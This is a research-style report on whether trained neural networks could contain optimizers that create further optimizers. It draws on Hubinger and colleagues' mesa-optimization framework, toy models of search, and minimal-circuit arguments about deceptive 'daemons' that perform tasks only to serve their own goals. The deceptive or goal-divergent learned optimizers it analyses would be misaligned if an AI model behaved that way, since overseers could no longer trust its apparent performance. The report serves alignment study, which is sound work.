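# Whether mesa-mesa-optimizers are likely to arise inside trained neural networks

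## What a mesa-mesa-optimizer would be

A mesa-mesa-optimizer is a hypothetical optimization process in an artificial neural network. Training a network is a form of optimization, because an algorithm searches for settings that make the network do well at some task. The trained network may also carry out its own search when it runs, for instance by comparing several moves in a game before choosing one. AI safety researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer. If its search found or built another system that searches, that system would be a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Little has been written about the idea, and most of that is argument rather than experiment.

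A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers choose a measure of how badly it performs, called the loss, or in reinforcement learning a measure of how well it performs, called the reward. An algorithm then changes the weights in small steps that improve the score. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, calculates which direction of slight change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight that way. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, puts an input through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic to produce an output. Any search the trained network itself does has to happen within a forward pass, across several of them, or in a process outside the network that its outputs start.

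### Optimizers, base and learned

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined most of the vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They count a system as an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of candidates (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches for weights that give a low loss, and so does a planning algorithm. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably but does not qualify, because its designer did the searching beforehand. Image classifiers generally don't qualify either, because the search that produced them happened during training.

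The training process is the base optimizer, and the loss or reward by which it selects is the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself runs an optimization process. Hubinger and colleagues take *mesa* from the Greek for "below" and use it as the opposite of *meta*. The criterion that the network uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Nobody specifies this criterion; it is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, and it can diverge from the base objective when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as a loose analogy: natural selection favours reproductive fitness, and it produced human brains, which plan, pursue their own aims and sometimes decide against having children.

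Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. Evan Hubinger defended that choice on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. He argued that a network that searches and one that follows a bundle of heuristics can act identically on all the training data and then act differently on new data. A mesa-mesa-optimizer is somewhat harder to identify from behavior, because watching a network solve hard problems does not reveal how many searches it runs or whether one search produced another.

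Abram Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that the definition covers selection, where a process weighs candidates and returns one, but not control, where a system such as a thermostat steers towards a target as it goes along. Demski would let "optimization" cover both. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* considers only selection and treats it as a matter of degree. A process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best, and gradient descent and the route-finding algorithm A* are central examples. There is good reason to keep the narrow definition for the second level. If control counted, a learned optimizer that settled on any simple rule for correcting errors as it went would already have produced a second optimizer, and the question would lose most of its interest.

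Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network and caution against reading it as a subsystem or subagent. A mesa-optimizer "is simply a neural network that is implementing some optimization process". The term "mesa-mesa-optimizer" describes one algorithm finding or building another, though it is even easier to misread as a small agent inside a larger one. The convention of calling the whole network the optimizer does not carry over entirely, because the whole network is already the first mesa-optimizer. The further optimizer has to be either part of the network's computation or something outside the network.

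### The scheme of levels

*Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, a post from 2022, extended this framework downwards. It numbers the levels from zero and attaches an alignment problem to each. Level 0 concerns the fit between human values and the base objective, Level 1 the fit between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and Level 2 the fit between the mesa-objective and the objective of whatever optimizer the mesa-optimizer creates. The post's simplest illustration is an agent that learns to solve mazes in which the exit always sits at position (10, 10). Writing $x$ for the agent's position, the three objectives are these:

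| Level | Optimizer | Objective | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gradient descent | Get the agent to the exit | minimize $\lVert x - x_{\text{exit}} \rVert$ |
| 1 | The trained network | Reach position (10, 10) | minimize $\lVert x - (10,10) \rVert$ |
| 2 | An algorithm that the network devises while it runs | Get far from the origin | maximize $\lVert x \rVert$ |

In a ten-by-ten maze with the exit in the far corner, all three objectives favour the same spot. If the designers move the exit, the base objective favours the new location while the other two still favour the far corner. If they enlarge the maze to twenty by twenty, the Level 2 objective stops favouring the far corner too, because (10, 10) is about 14 units from the origin and the new far corner is about 28.

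In the post's second story about evolution, natural selection produces a human who decides that a successful paperclip factory would bring happiness and status, and so builds an AI that maximizes paperclips. The author concluded that developers should avoid learned optimizers, since aligning one would not guarantee the alignment of those it creates. In a note added in 2023, the author called the post confused and no longer regarded avoiding mesa-optimizers as a coherent aim. This change doesn't affect the definitions of the levels, which only name positions in a chain.

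The two stories look similar but differ in what the optimizer chooses among. A human engineer chooses among designs for machines, some of which perform search, whereas the maze agent presumably chooses among moves. It is hard to see how choosing among moves could produce a new algorithm with its own goal. The post has the agent implement such an algorithm but doesn't describe the search that found it.

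### What the first search has to range over

A search can produce an optimizer only if some of the candidates it searches through are optimizers. Gradient descent meets this condition because it searches through settings of a network, and a network can run a search. Hubinger and colleagues define the base objective as the criterion for selecting between possible systems and the mesa-objective as the criterion for selecting between possible outputs. Those outputs usually don't run searches, so a mesa-optimizer's search would not usually produce another optimizer.

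In symbols, let $L(\theta)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$. Training looks for

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta),$$

and $\theta^{*}$ specifies a program. Suppose that this program is a mesa-optimizer. On an input $s$ it computes

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} m(a, s),$$

where $m$ is the mesa-objective and $A$ the set of candidates. If $A$ is the set of legal moves in a game, then $a^{*}$ is a move, however clever the search that found it, and the chain ends there. A second level requires the network to search a set $P$ of programs instead:

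$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P} m(p, s).$$

The program $p^{*}$ must then run, and in running it must compute something of the form $\arg\max_{b \in B} k(b, z)$, with candidates $B$, an input $z$ and a criterion $k$ of its own. (Real searches only approximate these maxima and minima. Nothing turns on that.)

The condition is necessary but far from sufficient, because the set $P$ has to contain optimizers and the search has to settle on one of them. A policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each situation, is a program in the relevant sense, but it may be just a lookup table or a few rules of thumb, and a search over policies may never return anything else. Plans are harder to classify. A plan that lists moves is an output like any other, but a plan can also include the step "write a program that finds the best route", and whoever carries it out ends up with an optimizer.

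This condition follows from the definitions in Hubinger and colleagues' paper and the 2022 post, though neither states it. Hubinger and colleagues do describe the position that a first-level optimizer would occupy if it met the condition. They discuss Comprehensive AI Services, a model of AI development in which services develop further services in a long chain. They remark that a service in the middle could be both a mesa-optimizer relative to the service that produced it and a meta-optimizer, their term for a system whose task is to produce an optimizer, relative to the service below it.

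*Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a post by Hubinger about the smallest circuits that solve a given task, describes a computation that plainly meets the first half of the condition. Hubinger imagines tasks of the form "classify this image according to this training data". He supposes that if the tasks are varied enough, the smallest circuit that handles them all "first searches for a good policy and then runs it". In effect, the circuit trains a small model on the data it receives and then applies it. The circuit searches over models, so it could find an optimizer. Hubinger's argument requires only that on some task the model behaves deceptively, by which he means that it generalizes in a harmful way. A model can do that without searching for anything.

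### Three routes to an optimizer beneath an optimizer

In the strictest sense, a mesa-mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that the network's own search finds at runtime. The weights hold a procedure for finding programs, but the program that does the second search exists only in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers during a run. A different input might have led to a different program. Hubinger's circuit would be an example of this whenever the model it finds also performs a search.

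Gradient descent may also write both loops into the weights. Picture a network that plays a board game and has learned, for each of its own moves $a$, to look for the opponent's best reply $b$, so that it computes

$$\max_{a} \min_{b} v(a, b),$$

where $v$ is the value to the network of the resulting position. One search calls another as a step, and that is nested search. But the outer search did not find the inner one. It compared moves, never methods of finding replies; training settled the method. Strictly speaking the network is a single mesa-optimizer with a complicated inside.

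In the board-game network, both loops are part of the weights, and gradient descent can correct either one directly when it raises the loss. An optimizer that the network finds at runtime is selected by the network's own search, according to the mesa-objective. Gradient descent can affect it only by adjusting the procedure that finds such optimizers. The two structures therefore differ in how they could arise and in what the inner search is likely to optimize for, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

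Some cases fall between nested search and mesa-mesa-optimization. A network might search for a subgoal, such as reaching a certain door, and pass it to a route-finder that training built. It seems best to class this as nested search, since the outer search gives the route-finder a new objective on each run but doesn't change how it searches. Someone mainly worried about unintended objectives could still fairly call it a weak form of mesa-mesa-optimization.

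The remaining route is for the network to write a program that a computer then runs outside the network's weights. An optimizer that a mesa-optimizer builds this way is also a mesa-mesa-optimizer, because the network's search produced it while the network was running, but it does not arise *inside* a trained network. Estimates of how likely further levels are can therefore differ considerably depending on whether they include the programs that a network writes.

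*Alignment Problems All the Way Down* already distinguishes an optimizer made within the forward pass from one that a network makes by writing and executing code. This report also treats nested search produced by gradient descent as a separate case and does not call it second-level. That choice and the verdicts on the four cases that follow are this report's conventions, not settled usage.

### Four test cases

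**A tree search that calls a sub-search.** A chess program explores a tree of moves and, at the end of each branch, runs a short search through captures to check that the position is stable. If programmers wrote both searches, there is no mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about the strongest chess, Go and Shogi systems of the time, in which learned heuristics guided a hand-written tree search. A network that had learned the whole procedure in training would be a mesa-optimizer, but it would still have no second level, because its outer search ranges over moves and its sub-search is already encoded in the weights.

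**An in-context learner that fits a straight line.** In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), followed by the number 4, and the network answers 9. It may have arrived there by looking for the slope $\alpha$ and intercept $\beta$ that minimize the squared error

$$\sum_i (y_i - \alpha x_i - \beta)^2.$$

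In 2023 von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, perform mesa-optimization, which they describe as a learned process that runs within the forward pass. In transformers trained to predict simple dynamical systems, they could read the correct next observation out of the activations more accurately at deeper layers, as one would expect if the network were improving an internal prediction model step by step.

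Such a search would be a first level. It returns the pair $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, which gives the rule "double it and add one". That rule is a program of sorts, so the search does range over programs in a weak sense, but no choice of slope and intercept gives a rule that itself searches. Even the first level is open to dispute, because a network whose arithmetic merely matches gradient steps on squared error may not represent an objective that could be swapped for another. Under a strict reading of the definition, such a network would not be an optimizer.

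**An in-context learner that acquires a planning routine from examples.** Suppose the input shows several mazes with the shortest path marked in each, followed by an unmarked maze. Suppose also that the network compares candidate procedures by how well they reproduce the marked paths. It selects one that explores outwards from the start until it reaches the exit and then traces the path back, and it runs this procedure on the new maze. The network has searched over procedures and found one that itself searches, so that procedure would be a mesa-mesa-optimizer in the strict sense. This is the only one of the four cases in which the second level would arise wholly inside the network.

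The network could also give the same answers if it learned a path-finder during training and the examples only activate it. In that case, the network did not find the path-finder at runtime, and there is no second level. Distinguishing these two mechanisms requires evidence about the network's internals, or at least a test that uses a kind of planning the network could not have learned in training.

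Research on learned reinforcement learning offers a partial example of this case. Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues trained networks on varied tasks and claimed that the networks had learned to run their own learning procedures. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues cited this work as the closest that existing machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimizers. A learned procedure that improves policies searches over policies, which could themselves be optimizers. But a second level would arise only if the procedure reached a policy that itself did some planning, and the procedure's success alone gives no reason to think that it did.

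An AI agent that writes and runs a search program could create a mesa-mesa-optimizer. For example, an agent asked to route a delivery van around a dozen addresses might write and run a program that tries many orderings and keeps the shortest. The program is clearly an optimizer, because it searches and its objective, total distance, is written in the code. Whether it is a second-level optimizer depends on how the agent's network produced it. If the network weighed different programs against a goal and chose this one, the network is the mesa-optimizer and the program is the mesa-mesa-optimizer. If the network reproduced a standard solver that appeared many times in its training text, the program is still an optimizer, but no learned search found it, so the first level is missing.

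### The rival positions

People who expect further levels of mesa-optimization extend the argument for the first. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is a compact way of doing well across varied situations, and they support this with a toy model of where optimization effort is best spent. Little of this argument depends on the outer process being gradient descent. A learned optimizer that faced varied problems and favoured simple solutions might also be pushed towards solutions that use search. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* says it would not be surprising if learned optimizers did favour simple solutions.

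*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* rejects the claim that training produces even a first mesa-optimizer, without which there can be no second. Other sceptics accept that training could produce one but doubt that it would produce another. A capable optimizer would have reason not to create a powerful one whose goals differ from its own, as the 2022 post concedes. Another reason for doubt is that a forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps. A reader of *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* also asked why a fast program would search for a good policy when it could have the policy built in.

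The 2022 post falls between these camps, and its answer depends on where the new optimizer would run. Its author thinks a network is incredibly unlikely to set up a virtual machine within its own forward pass and run a new optimizer there. The author finds a further level much easier to imagine once people give a network resources that outlast a single pass, above all the ability to write and run programs.

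## The case that the pressures producing one learned optimizer produce another

The argument for a second level reuses the two main reasons Hubinger and colleagues give for the first. Systems that work out what to do case by case do better in varied environments, and a search procedure is a short way to encode a complicated policy. If these reasons hold for any search over programs, some of the programs that a learned optimizer finds should search too.

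### Why varied environments favour search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. An optimizer applies one bit each time it halves the set of remaining candidates, so narrowing a million policies to about a thousand takes ten bits. They hypothesize that reaching any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can supply them at runtime by searching.

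Halvings are hard to count for gradient descent, which adjusts one set of weights rather than narrowing down a list of candidates. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the blog version of this part of the paper, and someone suggested a measure in reply. If a fraction $q$ of all possible weight settings would do at least as well as the trained network, then training has applied $-\log_2 q$ bits. Calculating $q$ for a large network would be impractical, so the bits are mainly useful for reasoning about trade-offs.

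Tuning in advance is enough for tic-tac-toe, where simple rules give perfect play, but it works less well when most situations are new. Training has to find rules that work in every situation, while a search at runtime only has to find a good action for the current one. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, whose responses evolution had to fix in advance and keep simple, with animals, whose nervous systems can work out a response to their current situation.

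Commenters disagreed about how often search is necessary. One critic thought that a large enough bundle of learned heuristics could play chess well, and noted that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, is still very good without its hand-written tree search. (A reply put it at about International Master level without the search, which is strong but not superhuman.) Another reader illustrated the limits of heuristics with a game in which two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and the hash function SHA-256 scrambles the string after each turn. The first player wins if the string's first binary digit is 1 after ten turns. The scrambling leaves no obvious pattern to learn, so a player apparently has to try out the possible continuations. The critic accepted the example but said the claim about heuristics was meant for "realistic" tasks. On that view, search is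 indispensable only where there are no regularities to exploit, and elsewhere the choice between search and heuristics depends on which takes fewer resources.

Another comment pointed out that search also generalizes well only if the searcher knows its options, their consequences and how good those consequences would be. AlphaZero, for example, has the exact rules of its games. A learned optimizer searching for programs would need something comparable, such as worked examples to test each candidate on.

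### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues turn the argument into a formula. An environment has $N$ different instances, and each requires a completely distinct policy. $P$ is the total optimization power of training, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained network applies optimization power $x$ at runtime in each instance, and $f(x)$ is what training must spend to produce a network capable of that. The rest of the training effort, $P - f(x)$, goes into tuning the network's habits. Since no habit helps in more than one instance, each instance receives only $1/N$ of that effort. The network's own effort does not have to be shared out in this way, because the network can direct all of it at the instance it currently faces. The best $x$ is the one that makes the total effort per instance largest:

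$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{subject to } f(x) \le P.$$

Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified. For illustration, let $f(x) = x^2$, so that each extra unit of runtime search takes more optimization power than the last, and let $P = 10{,}000$.

| Instances ($N$) | Effort per instance from tuning alone | Best $x$ | Effort per instance at the best $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
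| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Search is barely worth having with ten instances. With a thousand, tuning is nearly useless and the entire training budget is best spent on the optimizer, since $100^2 = 10{,}000$. Search then raises the effort in each instance tenfold.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the instances have nothing in common. A commenter objected that GPT-2, an early language model, did very well across tasks with a single prediction policy. If all the instances shared one policy, tuning would count in full for every instance, the expression would become $P - x^2 + x$, and the best $x$ would be one half for any $N$.

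It is also doubtful that $f(x)$ is independent of $N$. Hubinger and colleagues reason that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same in any environment. A critic called this "blatantly false", because practical optimizers have domain knowledge built in, and some problems that are hard in general become easy for an algorithm that exploits their structure. The reply was that $f(x)$ does vary, but that environments may differ more in how much optimization they need. This matters because if $f(x)$ rose in proportion to $N$, for instance as $f(x) = Nx^2/10$, the best $x$ would be 5 whether there were ten instances or a thousand, so greater variety would not call for a stronger optimizer.

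### The same calculation one level down

Hubinger and colleagues apply the model only to training, so the following extension is this report's own. The network from the last row of the table has effort $x = 100$ for each instance. If an instance breaks up into $M$ sub-problems that each need a different solution, the network can spread its effort over them directly, which gives each one $100/M$. Or it can use some of the effort to find an inner optimizer, which then applies effort $y$ to each sub-problem.

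Suppose that an inner optimizer of strength $y$ costs $20 + y^2$. The fixed 20 is there because a search procedure probably does nothing useful until most of its parts are in place, a difficulty that Hubinger and colleagues raise for gradient descent as well. The effort per sub-problem is then

$$\frac{100 - 20 - y^2}{M} + y, \qquad \text{subject to } 20 + y^2 \le 100.$$

For $M = 5$, the best inner optimizer has $y = 2.5$ and yields 17.25 per sub-problem, less than the 20 each would get without it. For $M = 50$, the network does best by putting its whole budget into the inner optimizer, which gives each sub-problem $y = \sqrt{80}$, or about 8.9, compared with 2 without it. The second level becomes worthwhile at nine sub-problems. The numbers are invented, but they show that the pressure behind the first level can reappear at the second, at least when the first optimizer has a large budget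 and many different sub-problems.

The runtime budget has to be large. In the environment with ten instances, the network has only $x = 5$, which doesn't even cover the fixed cost. The model also treats running an optimizer as free. That is a reasonable simplification at the first level, because training and running draw on separate supplies of computation, although Hubinger and colleagues note that limited computing power puts a ceiling on $x$. At the second level, both searches run on the same network. If the inner optimizer's work came out of the same 100 units at full price, each sub-problem would get

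$$\frac{100 - 20 - y^2 - My}{M} + y = \frac{80 - y^2}{M},$$

which is always less than $100/M$, so the second level would never pay. At half price it could still win: for $M = 50$, the best inner optimizer would provide about 2.9 per sub-problem instead of 2. The inner optimizer therefore has to get more done with each unit of computation than the outer search would, perhaps because it suits the sub-problems better.

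The humans in the analogy with evolution have an easier task than a mesa-optimizer inside a network, because the AI systems they build run on computers rather than in their own brains.

The sub-problems also have to be numerous and unlike one another. If one rule solved them all, the network could learn that rule and would not need an inner search. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* contains a story that could meet this condition. A language model learning to classify scientific papers develops an optimizer that writes summaries. To help with the summaries, that optimizer creates another at runtime to search for good descriptions of equations. A long paper may contain dozens of equations that need quite different descriptions. According to the post, the story probably requires the model to have some control over its own training, which makes it a weak guide to ordinary networks.

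Finally, gradient descent must not have already supplied the search machinery. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building a hand-written search into a network would reduce the benefit of learning one. A search procedure that training has written into the weights should likewise reduce the need for another. In the example above, the inner optimizer uses the network's entire budget of 100 on each input. Training could provide the same optimizer once, using 1 percent of its budget of 10,000, and the network could then use it on every input. If the sub-problems recur throughout training, this is far more efficient, and the result is nested search.

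A second level of optimization is most useful for problems that did not come up in training. Thane Ruthenis argued in a comment on a later post that such problems are common, since agents in the real world often face circumstances for which they could not have memorized a response. This is a good argument for general problem-solving ability, but it supports a second level only if the general ability that training provides is too weak to solve the new problems and strong enough to find a better optimizer.

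### Search as compression

The compression argument starts from training's tendency to favour simple networks. Engineers may penalize large weights, and even without a penalty, networks seem to fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones. A network also has a limited size, so it can do more if it encodes its policies compactly.

*Alignment Problems All the Way Down* uses routes between cities to illustrate how search can save space. For 1,000 cities, a table of the shortest route between every pair would need 499,500 entries. A road map and a search procedure take up much less room, and the procedure would stay the same length for 10,000 cities. Hubinger and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which training uses a single maze. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of the correct turns may be longer than a program that can find a path through any maze, so a strong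 enough preference for short programs could produce a general maze-solver. The saving depends on structure in the task, so a classifier trained on random noise is unlikely to gain anything from compression.

Critics doubt that gradient descent favours short programs strongly enough for this to matter, and *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* adds that search takes computation the network could use for a better policy. Even if the argument works for gradient descent, it applies at the second level only if the learned optimizer also favours short programs, and *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* concedes that it may not. Training might still produce that preference. Many programs will fit a handful of examples, and a learned optimizer with no preference among them will often choose one that fails on the next case. Networks whose internal search favoured short programs would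 make better predictions, so training would select for them.

The pressure to compress might be even greater at the second level. Hubinger and colleagues describe an "information funnel" in evolution, which selects DNA and so shapes the brain only indirectly. The brain's design has to be compact enough to fit in DNA, and they suggest that this may have favoured brains that search. Deep learning usually has no such funnel, because training sets every weight directly. But a program that a network finds at runtime has to fit into the activations alongside everything else the network is tracking, so it does face a funnel, possibly a very narrow one. This would favour a compact search procedure over a long table of answers, if the activations have room for a search procedure that works. If they don't, the network can find only short rules.

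### General-purpose search and recursion

*What's General-Purpose Search* (John Wentworth, posting as johnswentworth, 2022) gives a different reason to expect searches within searches. It defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Wentworth argues that good search methods spend most of their effort on smaller problems. For example, a program looking for a road route from Los Angeles to Seattle first finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and each of these is another route-finding problem. He is responding to the many people who imagine that search means generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, and who conclude that it is too inefficient for training to favour.

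Efficient search also needs heuristics to indicate where to look first, and a heuristic that works for planning road trips doesn't help with moderating an online debate. Wentworth answers that there are general methods for generating heuristics. The best understood is problem relaxation, which drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the solution as a guide to the original one. For example, the shortest path through a maze without walls is a straight line, so straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide to which corridor to explore first in the original maze. Heuristics also tend to suit many goals in the same environment. For someone with a crowded calendar, looking for a free slot first helps with planning both a meeting and a trip to the cinema.

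Wentworth combines these points with the compression argument. Training in varied conditions should favour a few general components over many specialized ones. Because search keeps generating sub-problems, a network can save space by using one search procedure that accepts any goal instead of a separate procedure for each. This is a good argument for nested search but not for a new optimizer, because recursion calls the same optimizer again. The search for a route to Sacramento uses the same code as the search for a route to Seattle, and training produced that code. Recursion may even make a new optimizer less likely, since a network that can apply one search procedure to any sub-problem gains less from a second one.

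Generating heuristics comes closer to a second level. Leon Lang observed in the comments that a heuristic takes in a problem and returns a solution or an easier problem, whereas a heuristic generator takes in a problem and returns a heuristic. A generator produces procedures, as a learned optimizer must do to produce another optimizer. Most heuristics, such as the formula for straight-line distance, are too simple to count as optimizers themselves, but a route-finder with a new heuristic searches in a new way. If a network tried several heuristics on an unfamiliar kind of problem and kept the one that made its search work best, it would have selected a search procedure at runtime. Whether one calls the result a new optimizer or the old one with a different setting, the network would be choosing how to search as well as what to search for, which recursion alone doesn't involve.

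This part of the argument persuaded Ivan Vendrov, the sceptic who wrote *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He called the existence of general-purpose heuristic generators a strong reason to expect inner optimizers resembling A*. He still rejected the compression argument, and thought recursion favoured such optimizers only in recurrent networks, which feed their results back into their own computation. His concession applies only to first-level mesa-optimizers, because training itself would have written the A*-like procedure into the weights.

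Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition of search is too broad. It seems to include matrix inversion, which can fit a line to data in one fixed calculation without comparing any candidates. This would make second-level optimizers much easier to find, since any sufficiently general formula that a learned optimizer produced would count as one. Sourbut prefers to reserve "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals, which is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

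### Predicting other optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a network could learn to optimize because it has to predict people. People plan, so predicting them probably involves reasoning about planning, and a network that can do this may be able to use the same machinery for its own planning. Predicting a person might even require running something like that person's judgement, including their motives.

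If the network is already an optimizer, this pressure would put a second search inside the first. Suppose a network has to choose an offer in a negotiation. It compares possible offers, and for each one it searches for the reply the other party would choose. This inner search ranks replies by the other party's goal, which the network has inferred from the conversation.

One commenter doubted that reasoning about a process lets a system carry it out, since a system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesize. The inference is more plausible for planning, because predicting what a planner will do means arriving at the same plan. Even so, the network could often predict people from their habits without working out their plans.

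If the network does plan from the other party's point of view, it could reuse a planner that training has already built and give it the goal it has inferred for that party. This would be nested search, but a second level in the strict sense would require the network to work out at runtime how the other party searches, including which options they consider and how far ahead they look, and then run that search itself. The network would have a reason to do this for someone who negotiates in an unusual way, but a standard planner with a different goal would probably predict most people well enough.

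## Why pressure for speed may not carry over to what an inner search finds

Search uses computation, so an obvious way to discourage learned optimizers is to penalize computation during training. Networks that already store the answer, or a quick rule for reaching it, would then score better than networks that have to search for it. But a penalty on the whole network can put very little pressure on the program that the network's own search selects, even though running that program adds to the total computation. A mesa-mesa-optimizer would be such a program, so the penalty may not remove it.

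### The minimal-circuit conjecture

Hubinger and colleagues reason that penalizing running time discourages leaving optimization to the network, and should push training to work out heuristics in advance. They therefore expect a time penalty to disfavour mesa-optimizers, though they expect a penalty on description length to favour them. Taking this to its limit, they offer what they call a speculative conjecture that the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

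A Boolean circuit consists of simple gates, such as AND and NOT, wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. Circuits suit the question because they cannot skip work. Even a gate that matters for only one input in a million adds to the size. If the conjecture is true, extreme pressure for speed rules out mesa-optimizers, and therefore also the mesa-mesa-optimizers that could arise inside them.

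A year earlier, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised a similar problem in *Open question* (2018). He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", a system with goals of its own that does the task well only because this serves those goals. He suspected that it could not. A daemon uses gates to work out whether it should do the task well, and a smaller circuit could leave those gates out and assume the answer is yes, so it would never decide not to do the task well. He had no proof. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and the useful part of one might be so entangled with the rest, or even encrypted, that no efficient method could extract it.

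Christiano's argument is narrower than the conjecture, since it covers removing the thinking about motives but not the search for good answers. A chess player who never wonders whether to try to win still has to find a move. Some problems also seem to inherently call for search. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves already contains an adversarial agent.

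### Hubinger's counterexample

Hubinger tried to settle Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, with an argument that rests on three premises. The first, familiar from the image-classifying circuit, is that for some families of tasks, the smallest circuit that can handle every task in the family searches for a good policy and then runs it. Hubinger finds this plausible because people also use machine learning for such tasks. Such a circuit would be a mesa-optimizer, so the premise contradicts the conjecture Hubinger had helped write three months earlier.

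The second premise is that the fastest search does not return the fastest policy. The machinery for finding a policy and the machinery for running it both count toward the circuit's size, and perfecting the policy may add more to that size than it saves. A programmer who needs a calculation done once writes a quick script and doesn't spend a week tuning it. The third premise is that on at least one task in the family, the policy the search finds behaves deceptively, in Hubinger's broad sense of generalizing in a harmful way.

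These premises concern a whole family of tasks, while Christiano had asked about the smallest circuit for a single problem. Hubinger closes the gap with a reduction. Suppose the family has $k$ tasks, and let $J_i(c)$ be the expected reward that circuit $c$ earns on task $i$. Let $c^{*}$ be the smallest circuit whose average reward reaches some bar $\beta$:

$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c} \; \text{size}(c) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(c) \ge \beta.$$

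Now merge the family into one large task $U$. Each run of $U$ begins in one of the $k$ original tasks, picked at random. The states of different tasks stay distinct, so the circuit can tell which task it is in, and no action leads from one task into another. The expected reward on $U$ is then

$$J_U(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(c).$$

This is the same average as before, so the smallest circuit that meets the threshold on $U$ is also $c^{*}$. If $c^{*}$ found and ran a harmful policy on task 7, it will do so whenever $U$ begins in task 7. $U$ is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

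A commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, or anything about deception. Any property that a circuit shows on one task in the family carries over to the merged task, and the converse is trivial because a family can consist of one task. Hubinger agreed that the result was more general than the post had presented it, and replied that the story about search was there to explain why a bad task should exist.

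The reduction is general enough that "runs a policy that itself searches" can replace "is deceptive". If the smallest circuit for some family of tasks finds and runs a policy that itself searches on even one task, then there is a single task whose smallest circuit contains a mesa-mesa-optimizer. But the reduction only moves the property from a family of tasks to a single task, so all the evidence that any circuit has the property must come from the premises.

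### Could the circuit have the answers built in?

The first premise drew the most criticism. The reader who asked why the policy wouldn't be built in argued that people use machine learning for image recognition because they don't know how to write the program directly, whereas the smallest circuit is by definition the smallest of all possible circuits, whether or not anyone could find it. The reader added that Christiano hoped minimality would remove unnecessary computation such as deception, and that it should remove search for the same reason. With several tasks, the circuit could work out which one it faced and run the matching policy. In a predictable environment, it could store even less, because it would need only the sequence of actions that works, not a response to every situation.

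Hubinger answers that a set of built-in solutions gets larger as the number of problems grows, while a learning algorithm does not. Suppose a table of solutions needs 100 gates for each problem and a learner needs ten million gates in total. The table is smaller up to 100,000 problems and larger after that. Real task families can be far bigger. If the training data for a task take up just 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ possible data sets. Hubinger's example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, roughly a bowl-shaped curve or surface. He would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent across all such functions.

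The critic conceded that a lookup table would lose on an infinite set of problems, but still expected the winner to be a collection of very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. Neither side had a proof, and the answer probably varies with the family of problems. A formula gives the lowest point of a parabola, for example, but no comparable shortcut is known for arbitrary convex functions, which include parabolas. Vendrov goes further than the critic and doubts that search is an efficient use of computation.

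Even if Hubinger is right about convex functions, the example supports only a first level of mesa-optimization. Gradient descent on a convex function searches over points, and a point is not a search procedure, even if it represents a straight line fitted to data. A second level requires that the family include tasks for which the best available policy is itself a search, and that the circuit not already contain a search routine that would work for them.

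That last condition is hard to meet. In a later discussion of Hubinger's argument, a commenter considered a system that must play many board games under limits on time and space. The commenter expected it to store tables for the most common endgames, compute everything else with a general method, and learn how to adapt that method to each game. The general method would then be part of the system from the start. Adapting it at runtime might change how the system searches, but much of this would be nested search.

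### How little the chosen program's speed matters

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* traces the failure to training, which rewarded the circuit for being minimal but not for searching only among minimal circuits. Hubinger calls supplying the missing incentive "forwarding the guarantee". A bias towards speed is forwarded if the searches it selects are also biased towards speed.

In 2022 a researcher whom Hubinger was mentoring spent a summer looking for a bias that forwards, and reported that roughly nothing had worked. Part of the write-up breaks down the running time $r$ of a search over programs:

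$$r = n(m + f + l) + f^{*}.$$

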